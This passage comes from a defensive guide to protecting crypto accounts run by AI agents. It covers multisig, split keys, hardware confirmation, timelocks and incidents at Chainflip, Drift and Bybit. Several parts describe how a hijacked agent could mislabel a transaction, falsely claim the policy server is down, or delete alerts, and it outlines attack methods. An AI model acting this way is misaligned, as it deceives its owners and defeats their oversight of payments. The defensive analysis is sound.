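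The agent's key can also be one of the owner keys. In a 2-of-3 account with two human owners, the agent and one person can then make a payment together, so each payment needs one human signature instead of two. But if someone manipulates the agent or steals its key, they need only one of the two human keys. If each key has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of that is 9.75%. In a 3-of-5 account with one agent key, the chance is 1.4%, because the attacker still needs two of the other four keys. The agent's signature also counts toward changing the owners and the quorum, which is more power than a bot that pays invoices needs. Two agents that run on the same model are a poor pair of signers, since a message that fools one will often fool the other.

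The third choice is a small separate allowance, which Safe supports through a module. The owners approve the agent's address, a token, an amount and a reset interval once, and the agent can then pay up to that amount from the account on its own signature. The allowance resets at fixed times, so the second formula in the previous section gives the most that a thief with the agent key can take. These payments don't need the owners' quorum, so a bug in the module's code could expose the whole balance however many owners there are.

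For most agent accounts, the best arrangement is probably to give the agent an allowance for routine payments and have it propose anything larger for the human owners to approve. The owners then have few enough transactions to sign that they can read each one. Making the agent a full owner is a weaker option, except perhaps when a single person has nobody else to act as second signer.

### Split keys

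A split key has a similar effect without a contract. It uses an ordinary account with a single private key, *d*, but several parties each hold only a share of *d*. A set number of them can sign together.

A 2-of-3 split can use a straight line, *f*(*x*) = *d* + *ax*, where *d* is the private key and *a* is a random number. The three shares are the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key. For example, the first two give *d* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2). One share alone gives no information about *d*, because a line through one point can have any height at *x* = 0. The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime. A larger quorum needs a curve with more terms. The parties usually generate the shares jointly, so *d* never exists on any machine.

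They can also sign without putting *d* together. This is easiest with Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin supports. The signer picks a random secret number *r*, publishes *R* = *rG*, computes a hash *e* from *R*, the public key and the message, and then computes *s* = *r* + *ed*. The signature is *R* and *s*, and the network checks that *sG* = *R* + *eQ*. Two share holders can each compute part of *s*. The first computes *r*₁ + 2*e* *f*(1) and the second computes *r*₂ − *e* *f*(2). The sum is (*r*₁ + *r*₂) + *ed*, which is a valid *s* for *r* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ and reveals neither share. FROST, a widely used protocol of this kind, gives each signer a second random number to block an attack on the simple version.

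Ordinary Ethereum accounts use a different signature scheme, ECDSA, which involves dividing by a secret number. This makes the parts harder to combine, so the parties have to exchange encrypted intermediate values. A flaw in that exchange can leak shares. THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, lost control of a vault this way in 2026. Its protocol required each validator (a computer that helps run the network) to produce a large number by multiplying two large primes. According to THORChain, the attacker's validator multiplied several smaller primes instead. The result was the normal size and looked fine from outside, but it made the other validators' messages leak fragments of their shares until the attacker could reconstruct the whole key.

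A payment from a split key appears on the blockchain with one ordinary signature. It costs no more than a simple payment and works on blockchains without smart contracts, and outsiders can't tell how many parties signed. But the blockchain can't enforce the quorum or any spending rules. The share holders' own software does that, so anyone who gathers enough shares can ignore the rules and spend the full balance.

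Multisig accounts and split keys also differ in how they recover from a stolen key or share. In a Safe account, one transaction removes the compromised owner, after which the stolen key can't approve anything for that account. Holders of a split key can make new shares of the same *d*. This protects the account if the thief has too few old shares to sign. If the thief has enough, those shares still produce valid signatures, and the holders have to move the money.

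TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* uses "split-key architecture" in a different sense, for a design in which an agent on the TON blockchain has a complete key of its own and a contract records the user as owner. That design is much closer to the separate agent and owner keys of a smart contract account.

Circle says the agent never sees either share in its two-share wallets. Cobo's *MPC model* describes a similar rule for its agent wallet, under which every share holder in a group must sign. According to the table above, such wallets resist theft well but need a backup in case a share is lost.

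### Guardian Wallet

The wallet design in *Guardian* gives each share of a split key a different job. The agent holds one share. A policy server, called the governor, holds the second and uses it only after a proposed payment has passed its checks. A human, called the sovereign, holds the third. Any two can sign, and the design has three modes: normal operation, manual override and emergency bypass. The modes presumably match the pairs like this:

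| Shares that sign | Mode | What the pair can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and governor | Normal operation | Make payments that pass the policy checks, with no human involved |
| Governor and sovereign | Manual override | Make payments without the agent, for example to move money away after its share leaks |
| Agent and sovereign | Emergency bypass | Make payments without the policy server, for example when it is down |

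This fits an agent account better than a split key with interchangeable shares. A manipulated agent can't get past the governor's limits without the human, and the owner can still reach the money if either the agent or the server fails. In tests with the parties on one machine, signing took a median of 1.1 seconds, and the policy check added less than 2 milliseconds.

Its main weakness is in the first row. The agent and the governor are both online programs, and a thief who steals both shares can sign without any policy check. A cap inside a smart contract account would still apply to that thief. The emergency pair has no policy check either, so a hijacked agent could ask the human to approve a payment the governor has just refused and claim the governor is down.

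Who runs the three parts matters as much as the mathematics. The project, now called AgentaOS, tells users on its website that they hold all three shares and that nobody can freeze their wallet. It presents this as an advantage over hosted services, and for some people it will be. But if a user installs the agent and the governor on the same laptop, one piece of malware can find two of the three shares. That user also gives up the kind of provider-wide halt that Bankr used.

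### Chainflip: 100 shares out of 150

Chainflip, an exchange that swaps coins between blockchains, protected its vaults with a much larger split. *Chainflip Backend* (Esau, Cremonese and colleagues, 2023), a security audit, describes vaults that need 100 of 150 validators to sign, using FROST. The network also replaced its key every three days. If the 150 keys are independent and each has a 5% risk of being lost, the formula gives a chance of losing 100 that is below one in 10⁹⁰.

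On 21 November 2026 an attacker took about $12.6 million from Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults, nearly everything in them. The transactions carried valid signatures that the network had never requested. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to an account that had registered as a validator the day before with the minimum deposit of 20,500 FLIP, the project's own token. The account never joined the active group, but registration was enough for existing validators' machines to accept its connections, because new validators have to be able to communicate with existing ones. The attacker apparently used the connections to exploit a flaw in a third-party networking library, run code on the validators' machines and copy the key shares. Chainflip has not yet confirmed every step.

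All the validators ran the same software with the same flaw, so the 150 shares were much less independent than they looked. Changing the key every three days didn't help either, because the first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker registered.

Only the sequence numbers looked odd to outsiders. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that withdrawals at the time had numbers around 315,000, while the attacker's had 39 digits. The data firm Bitquery found no other break in the sequence among 299,677 signatures since 2023. The Ethereum contract still paid out because the signature was valid and the number was unused.

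The response shows how awkward it is to retire a split key. The first 122.86 bitcoin left at 06:41 UTC. Eight minutes later an automated warning appeared in an internal channel, but it alerted nobody directly because the monitor was still on trial and had given false alarms. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault at 07:11, and a team member raised the alarm at 07:41. New keys were active by 08:22. The Ethereum vault is a contract that records which key it accepts, and Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* reports that the change of key took effect there at 08:53.

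Bitcoin has no such record to update, so the old key still controlled the old address. At 11:24, three hours after the new keys became active, the attacker used the old key to take the last 10.48 bitcoin. In its early report, The Block noted the payment and suggested it might be Chainflip moving its remaining money to safety, which Chainflip should have done as soon as it had the new key.

### Drift: two signatures out of five

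The Chainflip thief bypassed the holders of the key shares. At Drift, a trading and lending exchange on Solana, two legitimate signers approved the transactions that led to the theft.

Drift put its most powerful settings under a five-member Security Council. The council used Squads, the main multisig system on Solana, which stores a proposal on the blockchain and runs it once enough members approve. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the fullest technical account, describes a quorum of two out of five and no execution delay, so any two members could hand over control of the exchange immediately.

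The attackers spent about six months approaching Drift's staff. TodayOnChain's *Drift links $280 million exploit to six-month social engineering op* says that they posed as a trading firm, met Drift contributors at conferences, and eventually gained access through compromised code repositories and a malicious app. SolanaFloor's *Six-Month DPRK Plot Behind Drift's $285M Exploit Shocks Crypto Community* reports that they also deposited $1 million, and that Drift linked them with "medium-high confidence" to a North Korean state group.

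On 11 March 2026 the attacker created a worthless token called CVT, then traded it back and forth over the following weeks to give it a price history near $1. Meanwhile the attacker was collecting council signatures. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about a minute, which limits the harm from a signature given by mistake. But Solana also has a feature for people who sign offline, called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid until someone changes a number stored in a special account. By 23 March there were four such accounts, two of them linked to council members. The attacker evidently had two signatures that could be used later.

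On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member and moved to a new multisig. This routine change made the signatures the attacker had collected unusable, and it was the only event in the period that set the attack back. By 30 March the attacker again had two usable approvals. BlockSec suggests that the move may even have helped the attacker, because signers expect unfamiliar requests during a handover.

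On 1 April, Drift made a small test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, at 16:05 UTC, the attacker submitted the two stored transactions, at most a few seconds apart. The first created a proposal to transfer Drift's administrator role and recorded one approval. The second added the other approval and executed the transfer.

The new administrator could take the funds without breaking anything else. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, found that the attacker used a single further transaction to list CVT as collateral, price it from a feed the attacker controlled, give it the highest collateral weight and raise the withdrawal limits to about 500 trillion. The attacker then deposited CVT and borrowed real assets against it, in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. BlockSec puts the loss at $285.3 million, while Drift first put it at about $280 million, in a statement quoted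 in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Drift had held roughly $309 million. It warned the public about two hours after the attack began. The code, which three security firms had audited since 2022, worked as they had verified.

How the two members came to sign is still uncertain. Two days after the theft, BlockSec concluded that their keys were safe and that they had been tricked by misleading requests. Given Drift's later findings about a malicious app, software on a member's machine may instead have shown one transaction and submitted another for signature. Drift's description, "targeted social engineering or transaction misrepresentation" (quoted in Rekt's *Drift Protocol*), covers both explanations.

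Either way, the Squads contract correctly counted two approvals. A quorum proves that the required number of keys signed a particular message while they were registered. It doesn't prove that the signers understood the message or still agreed with it when it ran. At Drift, they had signed at least a day earlier. A quorum also doesn't prove that different people made the decision, as Humanity Protocol found.

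A higher quorum would have helped Drift, though less than the table shows, because 5% per key is far too low for a council that a patient attacker has studied for months. If the attacker had a 30% chance of getting a signature from each member, a 2-of-5 council would fall 47% of the time and a 3-of-5 council 16%. Four Pillars also recommends delaying such changes by at least 48 hours, which would have given Drift time to notice the first one. Signatures that expire would have forced the attacker to deceive both members within the same minute or so. Safe's signatures don't expire either, so its owners should cancel old proposals that were signed but never executed by using up their sequence numbers.

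Drift's withdrawal limits failed because the administrator could raise them instantly. Spending caps on an agent account have the same weakness if a quorum of owners can change them without a delay.

An agent that proposes transactions could do what Drift's attacker did, because it writes both the transaction and the message explaining it. Someone who hijacks the agent could describe a transaction as a supplier payment when it actually adds a new owner. The owners should ignore the agent's description and read the recipient, the amount and any change of settings from the transaction itself, on a device that the agent can't reach.

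## Confirmation on a separate hardware device

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores a private key and has its own screen and buttons. It gives the owner a place to read a transaction that software on the agent's machine can't alter. A payment goes like this:

1. The agent builds an unsigned transaction and passes it to the device through a computer or phone.
2. The device decodes the transaction and shows it on its own screen.
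3. The owner reads it and presses a button to approve or reject it.
4. If the owner approves, the device signs and sends back only the signature.
5. The computer submits the signed transaction to the network.

A hardware wallet keeps the key off the computer, so malware there can request a signature but can't make one. Humanity Protocol's seven keys were in a backup on a developer's machine, where malware could copy them. For most agent accounts, the owner key belongs on the hardware wallet and the agent should have its own limited key, because an agent key stored on the wallet would require someone to press a button for every payment.

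A passkey does a similar job with a phone, a laptop or a security key (a small USB device). The device creates a private key for one website or app and unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. To log someone in, the site sends a random number, the device signs it, and the site checks the signature. A smart contract account can accept a passkey as an owner key if the wallet's software sends the device the hash of a transaction instead of a random number. Apple and Google copy passkeys between a person's devices through their cloud services. A passkey stays on one device only if it is stored on a security key or the maker has tied it to that device.

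### Presence and understanding

A press proves that somebody was at the device. That is enough to stop a remote thief or an agent acting alone, but it doesn't prove that the person knew what they were approving.

A passkey prompt usually shows the name of the site and asks for a fingerprint. The amount and the recipient appear only on the web page or in the app, so the owner has to trust whatever produced the page.

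How much a single press covers also matters. Ledger, the largest maker of hardware wallets, points out that when a service requires a security key at login, an agent can't start a session but can use one the owner has opened. One press in the morning may therefore cover everything the agent does that day. Tech Times reports that version 5.8 of the YubiKey, a popular security key, can instead produce proof that a person who was present approved one specific action. That suits payments better, but a YubiKey has no screen, so the owner still reads the details on the computer.

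For the owner to understand a transaction, the device has to show what it does. Ledger's *Signing transactions and messages* asks developers to start with a page that gives the type of operation, such as a transfer, swap or approval, and the network. For an agent's payment, the owner also needs to see the amount and the recipient, and should check the recipient's address against a list that the agent can't edit.

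### A channel the agent cannot use

The agent must not be able to give the confirmation, whatever form it takes. Circle, for example, warns owners to keep agents out of the inbox that receives its login codes and to enter the codes themselves.

Circle also offers a login for scripts and agents, in which the agent can request the emailed code and has ten minutes to supply it. This is compatible with the rule only if a person reads the email and decides whether to pass the code on, since an agent that can read the email can log in without a person's approval.

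An assistant that runs on the owner's laptop often has access to the owner's browser, inbox and desktop notifications, and on many laptops text messages too, so none of these is suitable for approvals. A hardware wallet is suitable because software can't press its button, and so is a phone that the agent can't access. The process for replacing a lost approval device should also be out of the agent's reach. If a link sent by email can reset the approval method, anyone who can read the owner's email can take control of approvals.

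### Bybit

On 21 February 2025 the crypto exchange Bybit lost about $1.46 billion, according to Quicknode's *What is ERC-7730?*. Bybit kept the money in a Safe account, where several staff had to approve each transfer. Attackers had altered the web page where the signers reviewed what looked like a routine transfer out of offline storage. The page showed the expected transfer, but the signers' devices received a different transaction. That transaction replaced the program that controlled the account, and the attackers then emptied it.

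At Bybit, enough of the right people signed, and nobody had stolen their keys. Their hardware wallets should have revealed that the transaction had been switched, but the screens didn't show it in a form a person could check. index.vn reports that Bybit's chief executive, one of the signers, could not fully verify the details before signing.

### Blind signing and clear signing

Blind signing means signing a transaction that the device can't display in readable form. It happens because a call to a smart contract is a string of bytes. On Ethereum, the first four bytes identify the function and the rest hold its inputs. A device without information about the contract can show only the raw data or its hash. According to *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, hardware wallets require users to turn on blind signing before using it.

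Clear signing replaces the raw data with a summary. The guide's example shows a swap that sends 1,000 USDC and receives at least 0.42 WETH (a token form of ether) through the exchange Uniswap. The main standard for this is ERC-7730, which works as follows:

1. Somebody, usually the contract's developer, writes a description file. It names the contract and its blockchain, gives each function a plain title, and states how to display each input. USDC has six decimal places, for instance, so a wallet should show 1,000,000,000 as 1,000 USDC.
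2. They submit the file to a public registry.
3. Independent reviewers check it and publish signed statements that it is accurate, using a companion standard, ERC-8176.
4. When a transaction arrives, the wallet finds the matching file, checks that a reviewer it trusts has approved it, and fills in the actual values.
5. The owner reads the summary and signs the original transaction, which the summary doesn't change.

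Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023 and later turned it into a standard, ERC-7730. In May 2026 the standard's registry moved to the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. Bruikman (2026) announced the move on the foundation's behalf in *Clear Signing* and named Trezor, MetaMask, Fireblocks and WalletConnect among the contributors. Anyone can submit a description, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Because the descriptions are separate from the transactions, the standard can cover contracts that already exist.

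The owner also relies on someone else's description of the transaction, and a false one would be worse than none. In *EIP-7730*, the forum thread about the standard, one developer argued that reviewers can deal with a bad file by withdrawing their approval, after which wallets would refuse to show a summary. Another replied that this isn't always sufficient, because wallets would then treat a contract that reviewers had found to be malicious just like one that nobody had reviewed yet. I think the second developer has the better argument, because an owner who often meets unreviewed contracts will get used to the missing summary. Wallets should warn owners when a file is known to be malicious.

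Four Pillars also lists coverage and developers' incentives among the standard's open problems. Somebody has to write a file for every contract, and most of the benefit goes to users.

Clear signing would probably have prevented the Bybit theft if the devices had rejected any transaction they couldn't display in readable form. The attackers' contract would have had no trusted description, and the missing summary would have been a warning. But if the signers often had to approve unreadable transactions, they might have approved this one too. An owner can make the warning useful by keeping blind signing disabled on the device that controls the agent account and letting the agent use only contracts that the device can describe. This is a minor restriction for an agent that just pays bills, since hardware wallets have long been able to display ordinary transfers of major tokens.

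Even when the device shows a clear summary, the owner still has to judge whether the payment makes sense. If Lobstar Wilde had needed its owner to confirm the transfer on a hardware device, the screen would have shown 52.4 million LOBSTAR, and the owner would have had to notice that this was far too much for a $300 gift.

### How often people can be asked

Confirmation requests protect less when there are too many of them. The best measurements come from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The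 refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment and weren't spending their own money, so owners approving payments may do better. But I expect owners would also get worse with repetition.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, so a hundred approvals in a row would not justify an agent raising its own limits.

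People seem to pay attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but the gap is large. So an owner might do better to approve a month's supplier payments as one list, with names and amounts, than to press a button for each payment.

The other remedy is to ask for confirmation less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% drop in requests when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. For a payment account, the equivalent is a spending cap enforced outside the agent.

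### What should trigger a request

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking requests green, yellow or red by how reversible they are. This works for an agent that edits files and sends emails. On a blockchain, nearly every payment would be red, and the owner would soon ignore the colour. The amount of a payment and how unfamiliar it is are better guides to how much confirmation it needs.

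Suppose an agent makes 50 payments a day, of which 48 are for data and computing at under $5 each and two are supplier invoices for several hundred dollars. If every payment needs a press, the owner gets 50 requests a day. By that many requests, Anthropic's testers were catching one dangerous command in twenty. If only payments above $10 need a press, the owner gets two requests a day. Raising the threshold to $100 has no benefit, because the owner would still get two. The small payments total less than $240 a day, so the owner can cap unapproved spending at $250 a day.

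If payments don't divide neatly into two groups, the owner can decide how many requests they will actually read each day, perhaps two or three, and set the threshold to produce about that many. Two or three is a guess, because Anthropic measured the decline within a session, not over months.

Some events should trigger a request whatever the amount:

| Event | Why the owner should confirm it |
|---|---|
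| A payment to a new recipient | Mistaken and manipulated payments often go to an address the account has never paid |
| A payment that takes the day's total over the cap | A thief can split a large sum into small ones |
| A token approval for a new spender | The spender can withdraw the money later without the agent |
| A change to the caps, recipient lists, keys, modules or owners | It can switch off every other control |

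European banks have used a similar scheme since 2019, and an agent account can copy all of it. EU rules require a second check, such as a code or a fingerprint, for most online payments, and tie that check to the amount and payee. A bank may skip the check for payments of up to €30 until the payments skipped since the last check exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. It may also skip the check for payees on a trusted list, which the customer can change only by passing the check.

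A request that gets no answer should lapse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause when nobody responds, and that the request include this rule. An expiry date also prevents anyone from using an old approval after circumstances have changed, as somebody did with the stored signatures at Drift.

### Hardware checks on agent payments

Several companies now sell this arrangement. In March 2026, the payments company MoonPay (2026) connected its trading agent to Ledger devices, so that the agent finds a trade and the user signs each transaction. The user can still approve a bad trade the agent proposes, so MoonPay overstates the protection when it says there is no risk of the agent hallucinating and misusing the money. Moving money between blockchains and then investing it can also take several signatures, so an active trader will tire quickly.

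Ledger released its own toolkit, Agent Stack, in July. The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) contrasts it with wallets that let agents act alone within set rules, whereas Ledger's agents can only propose transactions. In October Ledger (2026) announced an addition called Agent Intent. The owner registers an agent, which then places proposed payments in a queue for the owner to approve or reject on the device when convenient. Hardware approval can work for card payments too. In one of Ledger's examples, the agent finds a flight to Lisbon for under $300, and the owner pays through Mastercard after confirming the exact charge on the device. Ledger says the tools are in early development.

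A queue does not suit an agent that pays a fraction of a cent for each request to a website. In a prototype listed on skills.cat, the owner signs a small allowance on the device once, such as 5 USDC a day for API calls, and anything else goes to the queue, where it eventually expires. This is the same pattern as a Safe allowance with larger payments left to the owners, and it works only if something other than the agent's own software enforces the allowance.

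### The tampered Ledger devices

In October 2026 thieves emptied hundreds of accounts whose owners had followed security advice and bought Ledger devices from an authorised reseller, CryptoBilis, which operates in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* puts the losses at $86 million to $93 million. Zetter's *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (2026) cites a later estimate by the data firm Bitquery of about $102 million from some 315 accounts, an average of over $300,000 each. Ledger has not verified the totals.

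Thieves bought genuine Ledger devices, fitted them with a hidden circuit board and returned them to resellers, according to The Paypers' *Ledger launches Atom secure phone after wallet tampering*. When a new owner sets up a Ledger, the device displays a 24-word recovery phrase to write down as a backup. The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026) reports that Ledger found the implant captured this phrase and sent it over the mobile phone network. The implant didn't interfere with the security chip, the software or any transaction.

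The key left the device only during setup, when the device showed it to the owner as a recovery phrase. Anyone with that phrase can regenerate the key on another device, so the thieves didn't need the owners to press a button to confirm. Clear signing couldn't help either, since the owners' devices took no part in the thefts.

Buyers had little chance of noticing the tampering. Mark Karpelès, who once ran the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, bought a tampered Ledger wallet in Malaysia. Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026) reports that the wallet came in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's Genuine Check because the chip that the check examines was real. Karpelès said the only reliable test was to open the device.

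The problem involved more than one seller. Zetter reports that the hardware researcher Joe Grand had found earlier implants in devices from unauthorised online sellers and told Ledger in March. Coin Insider's *Ledger Warns Berlin Wallet Buyers as Hardware Tampering Probe Expands* reports that Ledger said on 18 November it had also found tampered devices in Berlin and was checking two suspected ones in Dubai. Ledger knew of no case involving a device bought from its own website.

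Ledger advises people who may be affected to create a new recovery phrase on a device bought directly from the company and move their money to the new accounts. Entering the old phrase into the new device would leave the thief with a working copy. The owner of a smart contract account can usually replace the owner key instead of moving the money, if they act before the thief does.

A multisig would have made the stolen phrases much less useful, but only if its devices came from different sellers, since three Ledgers from one CryptoBilis order could all have had the implant. One of the keys could also be on a security key, which never displays its secret, so this kind of implant would have nothing to read. But if the security key breaks, there is no phrase to restore from, so the account needs another way to replace it.

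## Delayed execution and cancellation

A transaction signed by the owner, or by a quorum of owners, normally takes effect within seconds, so someone who approves the wrong one has no time to cancel it. With an execution delay, often called a timelock, the account's contract records the approved transaction and holds it for a set time, during which somebody can cancel it. If Drift had used a delay, anyone could have seen the pending change of administrator before it gave the attacker any power.

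Timelocks became common in DAOs, organisations whose members vote with tokens on treasury spending and software changes. Zodiac Wiki's *Delay Modifier* describes the wait as time for members to prepare for a change, or to leave before it happens. The owner of an agent account mainly needs that time to stop a payment that the agent shouldn't have made or that a thief has signed.

### The Zodiac Delay Modifier

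Gnosis Guild, which develops add-ons for Safe accounts, offers a small contract called the Delay Modifier. It sits between a Safe account and a module, so that the module's payments reach the account only after a wait. An agent's address can take the module's place. Gnosisscan, a public explorer for the blockchain Gnosis Chain, publishes the code of a working copy, in which a payment goes through these steps:

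1. The agent sends the payment to the delay contract. The contract gives it the next number in a queue, say 7, and stores its hash and the time. It also publishes the full details in a log that monitoring software can read.
2. The payment waits out the cooldown, which starts when it enters the queue.
3. Anyone can then run payment 7 by supplying its details again. The contract checks that the cooldown has passed, that the details match the stored hash and that payment 7 is next in line.
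4. If the contract's owner has set an expiry period, somebody has to run the payment within that time after the cooldown. The period must be at least 60 seconds, and a setting of zero means that payments never expire.
5. Until the payment runs, the contract's owner can skip it by moving the counter past its number.

With a 24-hour cooldown and a 12-hour expiry period, a payment queued at 9 a.m. Monday can run between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Tuesday.

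The queue runs strictly in order, so the owner can't cancel a payment without also cancelling any unexecuted payments ahead of it. If payments 7 and 8 are legitimate and payment 9 is a thief's, moving the counter past 9 cancels all three. The owner could wait for 7 and 8 to run and then skip 9, but if all three cooldowns have ended by then, the thief can run the three payments in a single transaction, leaving the owner no chance to skip 9. It is safer to skip all three and have the legitimate payments queued again. A payment that fails, perhaps because the balance is too low, also blocks everything behind it until it expires or the owner skips it. This is a good reason to set an expiry period, which also prevents anyone from running a forgotten payment months later.

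The delay contract's owner can also change the cooldown immediately, so the agent key should never hold this role. If the Safe account itself is the owner, skipping a payment requires signatures from a quorum of the Safe's owners. But the delay applies only to payments sent through the delay contract. The Safe's owners can still sign a transaction directly and have it run at once, even one that removes the delay. Anyone who steals enough signatures, or tricks the owners into providing them, can do the same.

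### Optimism's timelock guard

Optimism, which runs a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, designed a delay for the owners' own transactions. Cuesta Cañada (2026), in *Timelock Guard*, explains that the team built it as a guard, the kind of Safe add-on that can block a transaction. Take the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose Safe needs two signatures out of three:

1. Ana and Ben sign a $20,000 payment, as they would without a delay.
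2. One of them sends the payment and both signatures to the guard. Using the Safe's own code, the guard checks that the signatures meet the quorum. It then stores the full details and the earliest time at which the payment can run.
3. The payment waits in a list that anyone can read.
4. When the time is up, an owner submits the payment to the Safe. The guard blocks it if nobody scheduled it, if it is too early or if the owners have cancelled it.
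5. If Chloe objects during the wait, she signs a message cancelling that payment and submits it to the guard.

The guard stores the full details because, in Optimism's experience, monitoring software often misses log entries, and attackers can fool it into missing them. It also does not schedule the same transaction twice, so no one can use the still-valid signatures on a cancelled payment to put it back in the queue.

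Optimism's *Safer Safes* specification allows only a current owner to run a scheduled transaction. The rule is meant for a case much like Drift's, in which an attacker has tricked people into signing but has none of their keys. The attacker can schedule the transaction but can't run it.

The guard starts the delay only once it has a full set of signatures. CodeHawks' *Signers can delay confirmations indefinitely to bypass timelock then execute proposals immediately* (2025), a finding from a beginners' auditing contest, describes a contract that started the delay when someone proposed a transaction. Signers could wait until the delay had passed, then add their signatures and run the transaction immediately. Until then, anyone watching would have seen a proposal with too few approvals to worry about. CodeHawks' *Missing Transaction Cancellation Functionality* (2025) points out that the same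 contract had no way to cancel, so the delay would only postpone a bad transaction that had enough signatures.

Cuesta Cañada thinks a timelock could probably have prevented the Bybit theft. That seems right as long as someone other than the signers had read the waiting transaction, or software had decoded it, since the false web page that misled the signers could also have shown them a harmless entry in the queue.

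### How many owners it takes to cancel

Several owners may be hard to reach in an emergency, so one signature should be enough to cancel a scheduled transaction. But if one signature is always enough, a thief with a single stolen key can cancel every transaction the owners schedule, including the one to remove that key. The thief can't take any money but can block the account indefinitely, and might demand payment to stop.

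Optimism's answer is a cancellation threshold that moves. It starts at one signature and rises by one with each cancellation. It returns to one when the owners execute a transaction. For an account with *n* owners and a quorum of *k*, it never goes above

cap = min(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1)

The second number is the blocking threshold, the fewest owners who can stop every transaction by refusing to sign. In a 3-of-5 account this is three, because the other two owners are one signature short. The cap is therefore min(3, 3) = 3, and successive cancellations need 1, 2, 3 and 3 signatures.

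| Quorum | Blocking threshold | Cap | Signatures for four cancellations in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |

Suppose a thief has one key of a 3-of-5 account with a 24-hour delay. The owners schedule a transaction to remove that key, and the thief cancels it. The owners then sign a slightly different version, because the guard won't accept the identical one again. Cancelling the new version takes two signatures, so the thief can't stop it, and the key is removed a day later than planned. The owners should execute the removal before any other transaction, because any execution lowers the cancellation requirement back to one signature, which would let the thief cancel again. A thief with two keys can cancel twice in a row, which delays the removal by two days.

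The cap keeps the rule from locking honest owners out of cancelling. A thief with enough keys to cancel repeatedly at the cap is already a more serious problem, because those keys either form a quorum that can approve any transaction or are enough to block the account by refusing to sign.

The guard works much better against tricked owners than against stolen keys. If someone deceives three of the five owners into signing a transfer, all five still have their keys and can always cancel. If a thief has three of the keys, the honest owners have only two. The thief can then schedule three different transfers at once. The honest owners can cancel the first with one signature and the second with two, but cancelling the third needs three, so it goes through when the delay ends. Cuesta Cañada accepts this limit, arguing that an account with that many stolen keys has a bigger problem, which a separate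 mechanism should handle.

### How long to wait

A delay is useful only if it is longer than the time it takes to stop a bad transaction:

delay > time to notice + time to decide + time to get the cancellation recorded

A thief might queue a payment at 11.15 p.m., after the account's owner has gone to bed. The owner sees the alert at 7.30 a.m., spends 45 minutes checking the recipient against recent invoices and calling a colleague, then takes half an hour to fetch a hardware wallet, sign the cancellation and see it recorded. The cancellation takes effect at 8.45 a.m., nine and a half hours after the payment entered the queue. An eight-hour delay would have ended at 7.15 a.m., while the owner was asleep, but a 12-hour delay would have left two and a half hours to spare.

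The calculation should use the worst time of the week, because the thief can choose it. A small company that checks its account only in office hours might not see a payment queued at 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, so it needs a delay of about three days. The attack on Chainflip's Ethereum vault came at 2:10 a.m. New York time on a Saturday, according to The Block, and was over in less than ten minutes. Optimism's specification also advises allowing time for network congestion and for people to coordinate.

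Faster detection shortens the delay the account needs. An alert that rings the owner's phone until they answer could reduce the nine and a half hours to perhaps an hour and a half. If the account has several owners in different time zones, one of them is usually awake, and under Optimism's rule that person can make the first cancellation alone. The alert should go to a device that the agent can't use, because a hijacked agent could otherwise delete the alert.

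If nobody watches the queue, a delay only postpones the loss. In summer 2026 an attacker took about $20 million from BonkDAO, the treasury of a cryptocurrency on Solana, by buying enough tokens to win a vote. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* attributes this partly to the lack of any delay between the vote and the payment. But by the same account, the attacker submitted the proposal around 30 June and it ran on 6 July, so people had about six days to inspect it. It was disguised as a reward for voters and contained a hidden instruction to move the treasury's money. Another two days would have helped only if the result of the vote had prompted someone to read that instruction. An owner can test whether anyone is watching the queue by having a friend or colleague queue a small unexpected payment and seeing whether anyone cancels it.

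### Transactions stopped while they waited

Most public accounts of delays that worked concern votes and software changes. Companies have little reason to announce that they cancelled a bad payment, so the shortage of public examples doesn't prove that such cancellations are rare.

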